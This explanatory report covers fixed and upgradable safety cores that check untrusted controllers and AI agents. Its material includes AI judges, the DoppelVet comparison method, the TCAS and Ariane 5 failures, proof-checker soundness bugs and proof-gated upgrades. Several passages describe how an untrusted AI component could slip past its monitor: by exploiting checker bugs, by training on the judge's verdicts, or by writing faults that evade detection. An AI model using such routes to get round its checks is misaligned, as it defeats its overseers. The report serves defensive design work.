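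Fable 5 improved when it thought longer, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model to improve with more computation in both formats the researchers tried.

Models do much better when experiments can show them whether they are right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It needed less than half the computation of the best human expert on each task to reach the same score, and it cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

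The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, though the rate of improvement in final scores did not change. The two tests don't contradict each other, because picking good experiments and picking good proposals are different skills. Still, the contrast suggests that AI systems may improve fastest on work that someone can score.

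That would be a problem for a core with an AI judge. An agent's ability to pass tests, write code and run experiments would grow quickly, while the judge's ability to assess things that nobody can score might hardly grow. The gap could widen even if the designer used the same new model for both roles.

### An easier question for the same judge

Changing the question a judge is asked can also improve its judgements, without upgrading the judge. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that improve by saving new programs or notes, where one bad update can affect everything the agent does later.

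One test is a small simulated world in which an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Four of the possible updates reach the goal in five moves and earn 50 points, but two of them disturb the sushi. An approval rule based only on the points and the number of moves can't tell these four updates apart, whatever its threshold, because it gets the same input for all of them.

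A judge could watch everything the agent does, but it would still have to notice that something was wrong without having seen a better way to do the task. DoppelVet gives it one:

1. The software makes a copy of the agent and looks for other updates that get exactly the same result under the existing approval rule.
2. From these, it picks the one whose visible behaviour differs most from the proposed update's.
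3. It runs both updates from the same starting point and shows the judge both records. The judge rates how much riskier the proposed update is than the alternative.
4. It repeats the question with the records in the opposite order and averages the two ratings, since AI judges are often sensitive to order.
5. It accepts the update if the average is low enough and the update passes some fixed checks. If it finds no suitable alternative, or the judge changes its mind when the order changes, the agent stays as it was.

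In the sushi example, the judge might see one route that disturbs the sushi and another, just as fast, that doesn't. The harm is then plainly unnecessary, and the judge doesn't have to work out that a safer route existed.

Duan and colleagues tried the method with nine AI judges, from small open models to Claude Opus 5. They measured how often a judge rated a harmful update as riskier than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.762 to 0.940 in the simulated worlds and from 0.681 to 0.826 on records of customer-service conversations.

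In the simulated worlds, the weaker judges generally gained the most from having a comparison. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, went from 0.619 to 0.939, higher than the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5 scored without one (0.839). Claude Opus 5 was already at 0.994 and gained almost nothing. Newer models were not always better judges. Without a comparison, GPT-4.1 scored 0.493, about the same as guessing, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.780.

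The customer-service conversations were harder. Opus 5 scored 0.895 on them without a comparison, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the only other model to beat that score with one. So on realistic tasks, asking a better question did not fully make up for using a weaker judge.

Duan and colleagues then tested repeated updates by putting 464 small programs through ten rounds each, with every accepted update becoming the starting point for the next round. They turned off monitoring and rollback, so the approval step alone had to catch every mistake. Under the original approval rule, 30.39% of the runs degraded, meaning that at least one accepted version scored worse than the starting program on a hidden safety measure. With DoppelVet, two of the 464 runs (0.43%) degraded, and neither was still worse at the end. DoppelVet accepted about 90% of the safe updates, so it did not get this result by rejecting nearly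 everything.

Much of that fall came from adding a closer check of any kind. A judge that examined each update in isolation cut degraded runs to 10.78%, and a method with four AI critics cut them to 6.68%. The comparison then removed most of the remaining failures.

The main attraction for a designer is that the judge's weights don't change, so improving its accuracy doesn't bring a hidden change in what it counts as harmful. The code around the judge does change, but code is much easier to read and test than a retrained model.

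The simulated worlds are close to the best case for the method. They are small enough for the software to try every possible update, and no update was designed to fool the judge. With real agents, the software has to generate alternatives in ordinary language and may miss the ones that matter. It also has to replay the agent's work from the same starting point, which is hard if the agent has already sent an email or paid a bill.

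The results outside the simulated worlds were more modest. Duan and colleagues had each method choose between pairs of saved notes, then gave the chosen notes to an agent for 176 new customer-service conversations. The agent broke the rules in 34 conversations with the notes DoppelVet chose, compared with 40 with the notes the original approval rule chose.

A comparison can show only that an update looks no worse than the alternative, not that it is safe. If every route to the goal disturbs the sushi, the judge compares two harmful records, and the proposed update may pass because it does slightly less damage.

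## Running with a core that never changes: costs, faults and warning signs

An operator who freezes the core gives up some performance for as long as the system runs. The operator also accepts that the core may already contain a fault or may stop suiting the conditions it runs in.

### The price of an old envelope

The Boeing 777 shows why people accept the drawbacks of a core that never changes. Its normal controller is supposed to stay within the limits of an older design. Sha classes the older controller as a simple component, meaning that little about it remains unchecked after its long service. Even a better replacement would start without that record.

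The drawback is that the normal controller can't use flight conditions that it could handle but the core couldn't. Sha doesn't estimate the lost performance, but the car that has to stop within 100 metres gives an idea of it. Its core relies on the brakes being able to slow the car by 5 metres per second squared. If the core reads position and speed continuously, the fastest possible trip takes about 8.9 seconds, with full throttle to the 50-metre mark and steady braking after that.

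Suppose the manufacturer now fits brakes that can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared. An updated core could allow full throttle until about 61.5 metres, and the trip would take about 8.1 seconds. The fixed core still intervenes at 50 metres, so even a perfect driver can't finish in less than 8.9 seconds.

The same outdated number becomes dangerous once the brakes wear. A designer who plans to freeze the core can allow for wear by assuming braking of only 4 metres per second squared from the start. Each trip then takes about 9.5 seconds, and the car stays safe until its braking falls below that figure. Engineers can sometimes extend the recoverable region later by proof, but this changes the core.

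### Retraining the component to fit the core

In traditional Simplex, the baseline controller keeps control for good once it takes over, so the system can lose all the benefits of the better controller after one bad command. The Neural Simplex Architecture, a variant for controllers that are neural networks, reduces this loss without changing the core. After a takeover, the baseline controller keeps the system safe while the software retrains the network, penalising commands like the one that caused the takeover. Once the network's commands pass the safety check again, the switching logic hands control back.

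In the car, the network would learn to slow down before the 50-metre mark. Nobody has to verify the retrained network, because it is still an untrusted component. The developers tested the method on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas, and found that retraining made the network safer without much loss of performance.

Retraining works well here because engineers have proved that every state in the recoverable region is safe, so a network that learns to stay inside it learns to be safe. If the core is an AI judge, the same training rewards anything the judge approves, including harmful work it fails to detect. Takeovers would become rarer in both cases, so a falling takeover rate after retraining is poor evidence that the system is safer.

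### Ariane 5 and the limits of a good record

A component's long record of safe service applies only to the conditions in which it was used. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996 because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. This system wasn't a safety core, since it didn't check or override anything, but engineers trusted it and had left it almost unchanged.

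According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault lay in a function that aligns the system before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They had done this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the function to keep running, but the engineers left it unchanged, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

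The failure took less than three seconds:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so a value that depended on this speed grew far beyond its usual range.
2. The software tried to convert the value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The conversion failed.
3. The specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error. Its writers had random hardware faults in mind, which a backup unit can cover.
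4. The backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds before the active unit did.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up 39 seconds after the main engine ignited.

The engineers had found seven variables whose conversions could fail, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80% and partly because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large margin. This was true on Ariane 4 for the value that failed.

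The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The full flight simulations used a software stand-in for the unit, partly because the real one had already passed its own tests. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and trajectory reproduced the failure.

The board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it received, and checking each one against the limits on the equipment's use. A fixed core needs the same checks, and its operator should retest it whenever its surroundings change, even though its code has not.

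### A known fault in the sky

Operators sometimes discover that a core was wrong from the start when thousands of copies are already in service. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a safety core for airliners, tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb or descend, typically 25 to 30 seconds before a possible collision. If both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate so that one advises climbing and the other descending.

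Version 7.0 of TCAS II, the aircraft collision avoidance system, could reverse its advice if a pilot ignored it, but not while the two aircraft were at the same altitude and both climbing or descending. According to *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008), a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, researchers predicted early in 2000 that this rule could leave two aircraft descending together with no reversal.

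On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in Germany. A controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, then advised them to climb, but they kept following the controller. The Boeing's TCAS advised its crew to descend, and they did. The two aircraft stayed level with each other on the way down, so neither unit reversed its advice.

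Version 7.1 detects when an aircraft is not following its advice and can reverse that advice earlier. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* made it compulsory in Europe.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2000 | Researchers predict the fault |
| 2001 | The fault contributes to an accident near Yaizu, Japan |
| July 2002 | Aircraft collide over Überlingen |
| 2004 | Engineers propose a change to the reversal logic |
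| December 2011 | The European Commission adopts the regulation |
| March 2012 | The requirement takes effect for new aircraft |
| December 2015 | The requirement takes effect for existing aircraft |

Nearly 16 years passed between the prediction and the last deadline. Chabert and Drévillon estimated that the reversal fault would cause one collision every four years in European airspace. They expected one every three years when they included a second fault, in which pilots misread the advice "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" and moved the wrong way. That combined rate is more than 25 times the tolerable rate for an equipment fault. The estimate for the reversal fault rests partly on two events in one airline's records, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

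Investigators found eight more cases of the reversal fault in European airspace over five years. In each, only luck prevented a collision, and the cases came to light only because people were looking for them. Somebody therefore has to compare a core's decisions with an independent record, such as radar data, because an operator can't count on noticing faults otherwise.

The repair also did some harm. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, compared the two versions on about 8.4 million simulated encounters, which the US aviation authority had designed to push the logic to its limits:

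| Situation | Near-collisions that version 7.1 prevented | New near-collisions under version 7.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pilot ignores the advice | 648 | 40 |
| One aircraft has no TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both pilots follow the advice | 0 | 23 |

In the last row, the new version made things slightly worse even though the pilots did everything right. Nearly all of those 23 cases needed an unusual combination of equipment, and Chludzinski did not consider them a cause for alarm. The counts come from deliberately difficult encounters, so they don't show how often either version would fail in normal traffic.

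An earlier draft of the change performed worse when both pilots followed the advice. Chludzinski's team traced the problem to code for a situation that engineers had seen only in simulations, and the designers removed that code.

### Bugs in proof checkers

Lean's developers repaired their kernel much faster. A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Anyone who can prove False can prove anything, so one such bug can defeat a core that relies on certificates.

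In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several faults in Lean's kernel. The release notes for 22 July from Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding one. That fault mattered little, because an attacker who could use it already had easier ways to cheat. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it.

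When Lean's kernel processes certain definitions, it builds a simplified copy and checks the copy. The copy omits some parts of the original, so the kernel never checked them, and the disproof had a malformed expression in one of those parts. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

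The second checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but the disproof also got past a week-old version of it, because an unrelated bug made that version accept the part that Lean's kernel skipped. Lean4Lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. In its release notes of 28 July, Lean (2026) therefore urges anyone who checks potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda too. Freezing a second checker as insurance doesn't work if attackers know its bugs.

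The 10 August notes from Lean (2026) list twelve further changes to strengthen the kernel, five of which fixed soundness bugs. Two of those bugs also affected users of comparator, the tool that checks that a proof establishes the intended statement.

The notes for 14 September from Lean (2026) describe three more bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. In one, the kernel's answer to a question depended on which questions had come before. In another, the false proof also passed nanoda. The third resembled the Ariane 5 fault, because a 32-bit counter could run past its maximum and corrupt the kernel's memory. Exploiting it required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, so a core that was safe from this bug on an old computer could become vulnerable after a hardware upgrade.

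All three bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they pose little danger to a mathematician checking their own work. They matter in a safety core because it checks the work of an untrusted component, which could construct such input.

Most of the Lean repairs made the kernel stricter. A stricter kernel may reject some valid proofs, but it doesn't accept any new false ones. TCAS has no equivalent, because advising a pilot to climb instead of descend isn't stricter, and it can be the wrong choice in some encounters. A repair that only adds rejections is therefore much easier to trust, provided the system can do something safe after a rejection.

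Upgrades can also introduce bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) records a soundness bug in another proof assistant, Coq (now called Rocq), that arrived in Coq 8.20 and remained until Rocq 9.2.0. People who stayed on version 8.19.1 avoided it. Staying on 8.18 would have left them with a different soundness bug, which Coq's *critical-bugs.md* lists as fixed in 8.19.

That list also includes six faults that the developers had left unfixed as of version 8.20. For two of them, Coq's separate checker rejects the files that the fault lets through. A known fault may not require a change to the core if another check reliably catches the bad results.

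### Four warning signs

An operator with a fixed core should watch four things, using records that the untrusted component can't edit.

The first warning sign is a change in how often the baseline controller takes over. Operators should measure this per thousand commands or per hour, because the total will rise with use. If the rate climbs from 2 to 20 per thousand just after an update to the untrusted component, the new version is probably operating closer to the edge of the recoverable region. If it climbs with no update, the cause is more likely to be worn brakes or a failing sensor. A falling rate is worrying when the work has become harder or when developers have trained the component on the core's verdicts.

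After a bad update, returning to the previous version is safer than loosening the core. Both would reduce how often the core takes over, but loosening it would remove the protection just when it is in use.

The second sign is the share of cases the core can't decide, because a check runs out of time or the evidence is unclear. The effect of this share depends on the volume of work. Suppose a software agent makes 2,000 changes a day and the core can't decide 1% of them. Reviewing those 20 changes by hand, at five minutes each, takes less than two hours. If the agent grows to 20,000 changes a day and the undecided share rises to 5%, the review takes about 83 hours a day.

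The most dangerous response to undecided cases is to start accepting them by default. The operator should instead limit the agent's output, or keep the agent at a version whose work the core can still decide. Faster hardware may help if the core only needs more time, but the operator should first retest the core on the new machine.

Planted faults are the third source of evidence. The operator inserts known problems, such as back doors in code, and counts how many the core catches. Two collections are worth keeping. The first never changes, so a fixed core should score about the same on it every time, and a drop means something around the core has changed. The second contains faults written by the newest version of the untrusted component, so a drop there means the component has become better at getting past the core.

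Scores on small collections of faults can be misleading. A fall from 95 catches in 100 to 92 could easily be chance, while a fall to 85 probably isn't. Even with a perfect score on 300 faults, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1%. If the score on new faults drops while the score on the old collection holds steady, the operator should stop deploying newer versions until someone has improved the core or found a way around the problem.

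The fourth warning sign is a change in operating conditions. For every assumption behind the core, the operator should write down the permitted range and record how close the system comes to its edge, because a shrinking margin is a warning. Ariane 5's planned trajectory already exceeded the software's limits, and comparing the two would have shown this before launch. An operator who expects to break an assumption should keep the system in its old conditions until engineers have retested the core for the new ones, even if the records show no trend.

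### When freezing the system isn't enough

Freezing the system means keeping the untrusted component and its conditions as they were when the core was known to work. It is usually the safer choice when the trouble began with a recent change that the operator can undo, because the old version has evidence behind it and the repaired core may not have any yet. Freezing also gives people time to test the repair, which matters most in cases like the TCAS change, where a fix for one situation can cause failures in another.

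Freezing the system doesn't help when the core is wrong about the version already in use. Keeping every airliner as it was in 2002 would also have kept the collision risk. The European regulation requires pilots to follow TCAS advice even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, which makes the reversal fault less likely to matter. But Chabert and Drévillon assumed, from recorded flights, that pilots fail to respond to about 20% of advisories, so the rule couldn't replace fixing the fault.

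Freezing a company's own AI model does not protect the core from outsiders who can reach it. If anyone can submit a proof to a service that checks it with Lean, an attacker can use a newer model. The service then has to update its checker or stop accepting outside proofs until it can.

Some systems also keep changing after their operators stop updating them. An AI agent that saves notes and programs for later use can behave differently next month even if its model stays the same. To freeze such an agent, the operator has to freeze its saved notes and programs as well as the model.

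## Upgrading the core by proof against an unchanged standard

A designer changing a core can demand a proof that the new version still enforces the old standard. The new core may let the untrusted component do more, or check its work faster, but it can't allow anything the standard forbids. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the new core, because a small checker can verify the proof like any other certificate. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* makes a similar case for programs that modify themselves, arguing that if every modification has to carry a proof, people can keep proving things about the system while it changes.

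Researchers have used proof against an unchanged standard to upgrade both a controller's recoverable region and a proof checker. This approach requires a standard that can be stated precisely, and logic limits how far the method can go.

### A safe region that grows while the system runs

An overcautious recoverable region causes unnecessary takeovers. Maderbacher and colleagues built a version of Simplex that reduces these takeovers during use. The standard and the plant model stay the same, while the region grows and the baseline controller sometimes gains new commands.

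Their worked example has one variable, x, which must always stay between −3 and 8. In upward mode, x rises by 2 every control cycle, and in downward mode it falls by 1. The baseline controller can change the mode at the end of each cycle:

- If x is above 0 and below 5, it switches to downward mode.
- If x is above −5 but not above 0, it switches to upward mode.
- Otherwise, it leaves the mode alone.

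From any starting value between 0 and 1, these rules keep x between −1 and 2 forever. That is the first recoverable region. From 0, for example, x goes to 2, 1, 0 and then repeats. The researchers left a weakness in the rules because it helps illustrate the method. If x ever reaches 6 in upward mode, the baseline controller does nothing and x climbs past 8.

The untrusted controller's goal is to keep x as high as possible, so it soon tries to leave the region:

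1. With x at 2, the untrusted controller requests upward mode, which would take x to 4. The core works out what the baseline controller would do from there. It would switch to downward mode, and x would fall to 3 and then 2, back inside the region. The core therefore extends the region to 4 and lets the command through.
2. The untrusted controller next tries to reach 6. From there, the baseline controller would leave the system in upward mode, and x would reach 8 and then 10. The core can't extend the region.
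3. The core looks for a patch instead, which is a short sequence of commands that leads back to the region. "Down, down" takes x from 6 to 5 to 4. The core adds this patch to the baseline controller, and the region now reaches 6.
4. One more patch takes the region to 8.

The region can't grow past 8 because the standard forbids it. Its lower end stays at −1, although the standard would allow −3, because this untrusted controller never requests a lower state. The core only tries to prove safety for states that the controller requests, which saves a lot of work in systems with many variables.

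If no extension or patch works, the baseline controller takes over as in ordinary Simplex. The core also stops after a fixed number of steps and treats the state as unsafe.

Maderbacher and colleagues prove that upgrades of this kind preserve safety. A recoverable region must contain no forbidden state, and the baseline controller must never leave it. An extension adds only states from which the baseline controller avoids every forbidden state and either reaches the old region or enters a new set of states that it never leaves. A patch must pass the same check, and it doesn't change what the baseline controller does inside the old region, so the earlier proofs still hold.

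The new region therefore has both properties, and so will the one after it. A thousand upgrades are as safe as one because each new region has to meet the standard itself, not just be close to the previous region.

### Forty proofs a lap

The researchers then tested a simulated racing car on simplified versions of two Formula 1 tracks, Spielberg in Austria and Silverstone in the UK. The car must stay on the track, and if it enters the kerbs (the outermost 10% of the road on either side), it must leave them within 2 units of time. The baseline controller drives to the centre line, turns parallel to the road and stops. The untrusted controller follows a series of points along either the middle of the road or an optimised racing line that can pass very close to the edge.

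Computing the first region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. The first of the ten laps needed many extensions, and later laps settled at about 40 each. The car still needed extensions because it never finished a lap exactly where it had started. Each proof took less than a second, and checking a command that needed no proof took about 10 milliseconds.

Even a fraction of a second may be too long for a real racing car. In that case, the core can hand control to the baseline controller, finish the proof in the background and use the larger region next time.

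The core doesn't prove one exact position at a time. It expands the position into a box and tries to prove the whole box safe. Maderbacher and colleagues compared box sizes over 7.5 laps, starting with no region at all:

| Box size | Extensions | Times the baseline controller took over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 |

With bigger boxes, each proof covers more positions, so the core needs fewer proofs. But a big box near the edge of the track is more likely to include a position from which the car can't recover, and then the whole proof fails.

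Finding patches took much longer. In this test, the baseline controller started with a single rule, to stop if the car was near the centre line and pointing along the road. The core built the rest by trying manoeuvres that turn the car to one heading, hold it, and then turn to another. Ten laps took 4 hours of computing for Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone. The researchers therefore recommend finding patches in a simulator, then installing the finished core on the real system.

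A system that no longer needs new proofs may still need its baseline controller often. In another test, the untrusted controller poured water into a pair of connected tanks at a constant rate. The number of new proofs soon fell to zero, but the baseline controller kept taking over to close the valve and prevent an overflow.

All these proofs are about a model, in which the car can, for example, change speed instantly and point in only 36 directions. A larger region leaves less room for errors in the model. Near the centre of the road, an error of half a metre hardly matters, but on the racing line it could put the car off the track. Engineers should therefore check the model more carefully before they let the region grow.

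Some upgrades also need a measurement. If a car gets better brakes, a proof can show how much later the core may intervene, but not that the new braking figure is right.

### Milawa, a checker that installs its successors

The reason to extend a core that checks proofs is different. The simplest checkers accept only proofs with every small step written out, and those proofs can become too large to handle. Jared Davis's doctoral dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009), describes Milawa, a program that avoids this problem.

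Milawa starts with Level 1, a checker simple enough for people to judge by reading it. Level 1 checks a proof that Level 2 is trustworthy, Level 2 does the same for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. Level 11 is a theorem prover that can treat a whole sequence of search methods as one step of a proof, but it still accepts only formulas that Level 1 could prove.

One of the simplest upgrades is a rule that turns "A or B" into "B or A". Level 1 has no such rule, so it needs three lines:

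1. A or B. (This is given.)
2. Not-A or A. (This is always true.)
3. B or A. (This follows from lines 1 and 2 by the cut rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C". Here, C is A.)

Level 2 derives "B or A" from "A or B" in one step. To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that adds the missing lines to any proof of "A or B", and proved that the result is always a valid Level 1 proof of "B or A". Level 2 never has to run this function, because knowing that the long proof exists is enough. Level 2 has 26 shortcuts of this kind.

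Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how one checker replaces another. Milawa's kernel has 1,700 lines of code. The first 800 are the Level 1 checker, and the rest handle commands, including the one that installs a new checker:

1. The user defines the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic.
2. The user supplies a proof of the fidelity claim, which is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, a Level 1 proof of that formula exists.
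3. The current checker checks the proof.
4. If the proof passes, the kernel uses the new checker from then on.

The fidelity claim compares every new checker with Level 1, so Level 1 is the permanent reference version. Level 11 has to meet the same condition as Level 2, so small differences can't add up across levels, as they could if each level only had to be nearly as strict as the one below it.

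Milawa can safely replace its checker ten times because the definition of Level 1 and the roughly 900 lines of code that handle commands stay fixed.

### Why Milawa needs eleven levels

In principle, Level 1 could check a proof of Level 11's fidelity directly, but that proof would be far too large to build, and even a Level 2 version would be too large. Davis used Level 11 to find the proofs before anyone had reason to trust it, then translated each one into a form that the level below could check. This was safe because a mistake by Level 11 would only have produced a proof that failed the check.

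Davis and Myreen give the size of one moderately difficult proof at each level. They measure it in conses, the pairs of values from which the Lisp programming language builds its data:

| Level | Size (millions of conses) | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Failed after using more than 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | 4,310 | 1.5 hours |
| 6 | 426 | 46 minutes |
| 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
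| 11 | 27 | Under 3 minutes |

The proof at Level 11 is about 300 times smaller than at Level 2, and Milawa checks it about 190 times faster. The gains depend on the proof, so other proofs may benefit from different levels.

The proofs for the whole chain contain 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 GB. Checking them all takes five days on a specially verified system, or about 15 hours on an ordinary one. The proof for Level 2 alone takes up 1.7 GB, and early in the project Davis and Myreen doubted that anybody could build it.

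The fidelity claim prevents a new checker from accepting too much, but the checker may still reject valid proofs. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejected every proof would be safe to install but useless. A designer therefore still needs ordinary tests to find out whether an approved core is useful.

### Trusting Level 1

If Level 1 has a soundness bug, the whole chain fails, because an attacker could use the bug to prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything. Developers of an ordinary proof checker can fix such a bug and check the old proofs again. But in a core that replaces its own checker, an attacker needs to use the bug only once, because fixing Level 1 doesn't remove the attacker's checker once it has been installed.

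Davis and Myreen reduced this risk by verifying Milawa with HOL4, a separate proof assistant. They proved three things:

- Milawa's logic proves only true statements.
- The kernel's code follows that logic.
- The software that runs the kernel executes it correctly.

For the third, they built their own runtime, Jitawa, which has 8,200 lines of verified machine code. Together, the results show that Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error or prints only true theorems, for any input and any number of changes to the checker.

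The work uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel, though Davis and Myreen could not see a way to use either one to prove something false. Davis had written the kernel to be obviously correct, and many careful people had read his dissertation, which contained both bugs.

The guarantee can still fail. HOL4 could have a bug, and the processor might not behave like the model of it in the proof. Jitawa also depends on the operating system and a short unverified program that starts it. Davis and Myreen may also have made an error in their definition of a true statement. The regress of trusted updates still ends in things that people trust for other reasons, but they now have to trust one simple checker instead of eleven.

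A gate also has to make sure that the program it installs is the one the proof describes, because the fidelity claim is about a mathematical function and the computer runs compiled code. Milawa's logic and programming language are so similar that the kernel can translate one directly into the other, and users can't redefine the kernel's own functions. The code of a core written in an ordinary programming language differs more from the function in the proof, and somebody has to prove or test that they match.

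### A whole system under one gate

*svenvs*, by the developer emberian, applies the same idea to a system that can rewrite nearly all of itself. It puts an untrusted program, which can be an AI model, behind a gate that admits an action only if it comes with a proof. Changes to the system's policies, specification and proof checker also need a proof.

The gate uses Candle, a verified proof checker written in the programming language CakeML. CakeML's developers have proved that the main stage of its compiler produces only machine code that is compatible with the behaviour of the source program. The worlds inside the system are toy environments. In one, a program balances a pole on a moving cart. In another, a small language model with its safety training bypassed acts through the gate, which checks each action.

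The main result is that if the system starts safe and every change has to pass the gate, it stays safe after any number of changes, whatever the untrusted program proposes. The result also covers replacing the proof checker, provided the trusted checker proves that the replacement is a sound extension, meaning it adds no rule that could prove something false. Theorems already in the computer's memory then remain valid, so the system doesn't need to start over.

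emberian is careful to separate the parts of this that have run from those that haven't:

| Status | Part of the system |
| --- | --- |
| Proved and run | A program added a proven shortcut to its own code and used it. The cart and its watchdog improved their own control policies under the live checker. |
| Proved but never run | The system replaces the kernel of its proof checker, or its compiler, while it is running. |
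| Assumed | A sound checker can approve a logically stronger successor. |

The second row matters most to somebody who wants to upgrade a core in service. Candle's guarantees prevent code that runs inside it from touching its kernel, so a live replacement needs a separate program outside it. That program would have to recompile the kernel, move the system to the new version and resume. emberian has a theorem for each of these steps but hasn't carried out such a replacement. Milawa provides stronger practical evidence because it replaced its checker ten times, though in a much simpler setting.

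The proofs cover the gate and the rules it enforces. They don't show that the AI model behind the gate has good intentions, and emberian warns against reading them that way. An automatic test proves the basic theorems again whenever the code changes, but it doesn't cover the parts that involve Candle.

### Why a checker can't approve a stronger one

A checker can approve a faster successor, but it can't use its own logic alone to approve a logically stronger one, meaning one that can prove statements the old checker can't. It would have to prove that the successor never proves anything false, and therefore never proves a contradiction. Since the successor can prove everything the old checker can, the old checker would also be proving that it never proves a contradiction itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent logic that includes basic arithmetic can do this. By Löb's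 theorem, a logic can prove "if this statement is provable in this logic, it is true" only for statements it can already prove, so a checker can't even approve an exact copy of itself on the grounds that whatever the copy proves is true. Milawa avoids the problem by claiming only that Level 1 could also prove whatever the new checker accepts.

This makes it hard to design an AI system that approves its own changes by proof. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that if the system's rules for reasoning about its successors are too powerful, they lead to a contradiction and the system may approve obviously bad changes, but if they are too weak, it can't approve obviously good ones.

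A system can still move to a stronger logic if something outside it justifies trusting that logic. In *climber*, a small demonstration in Lean, a language model proposes new axioms, and Lean's kernel admits each one only with a proof that it is sound. The starting theory can't prove its own consistency. One extension adds the principle that whatever the starting theory proves is true, which lets the extended theory prove the starting theory consistent. This step is safe because Lean, which has a much stronger logic, had already proved the starting theory sound. The theory can keep growing, but only by adding axioms that Lean can prove sound.

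The outside help can also be an axiom that people agree to accept. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked with higher-order logic, the logic behind HOL4, which can't prove its own consistency either. They assumed that certain enormous infinite sets exist, which allows limited reasoning within the logic from "this is provable" to "this is true". For systems that replace themselves, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets. emberian traces the open assumption in *svenvs* to an axiom of the same kind, but found that the computation needed to connect them was too demanding to run.

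Most safety cores will never come near this limit. Proving that a car can stop in time takes school algebra, and a faster check, a larger region or a new patch can all use the same logic. The limit matters mainly when someone wants a core to hand over to a successor whose reasoning it can't reproduce. People then have to decide whether to accept the stronger logic, because no proof from the old core can settle the question.

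### Steps for an upgrade by proof

The three projects suggest a procedure that a designer could follow for other cores:

1. Write down the standard and the model of the system. Store them with a small root checker where the untrusted component can't edit them.
2. State the claim that every new core has to meet, which is that anything it permits satisfies the original standard. Being at least as good as the current core isn't enough, because the current core may have a fault.
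3. Let anybody propose a new core with a proof, including the untrusted component.
4. Check the proof with the root checker and confirm that it proves exactly the claim in step 2. Run at least one independent checker too, and reject the upgrade if the checkers disagree or run out of time.
5. Confirm that the program that will run is the one in the proof.
6. Test whether the new core is useful, since a core that blocked everything would pass the earlier steps.
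7. Install the new core and keep the old one. Record every assumption behind the proof, so that engineers know which proofs to redo when an assumption changes.

Step 4 is easiest when independent checkers already exist. Lean (2026) lists four kernels written in three programming languages, and anybody can submit another to a public site. Step 7 matters most for physical systems. If a car's brakes wear below the figure in the model, every extension that relied on that figure becomes doubtful, even if its proof was checked carefully.

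Computing time ranges from under a second for one extension of the racing car's region to five days for Milawa's whole chain. The human work used to take far longer. Milawa and its runtime took about four person-years to develop and verify.

The amount of expert work these proofs need is now falling quickly. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. As proofs need less expert work, upgrading by proof becomes practical for cores whose owners could never have paid for four years of it.

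### What a proof can't fix

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to get the standard right. One theorem about the new zlib, shown in Lean's presentation, is that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. A compression library should do this, but a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy the theorem without saving any space. The AI's version had to pass other tests too, but a core that relied on the theorem alone would have no such check.

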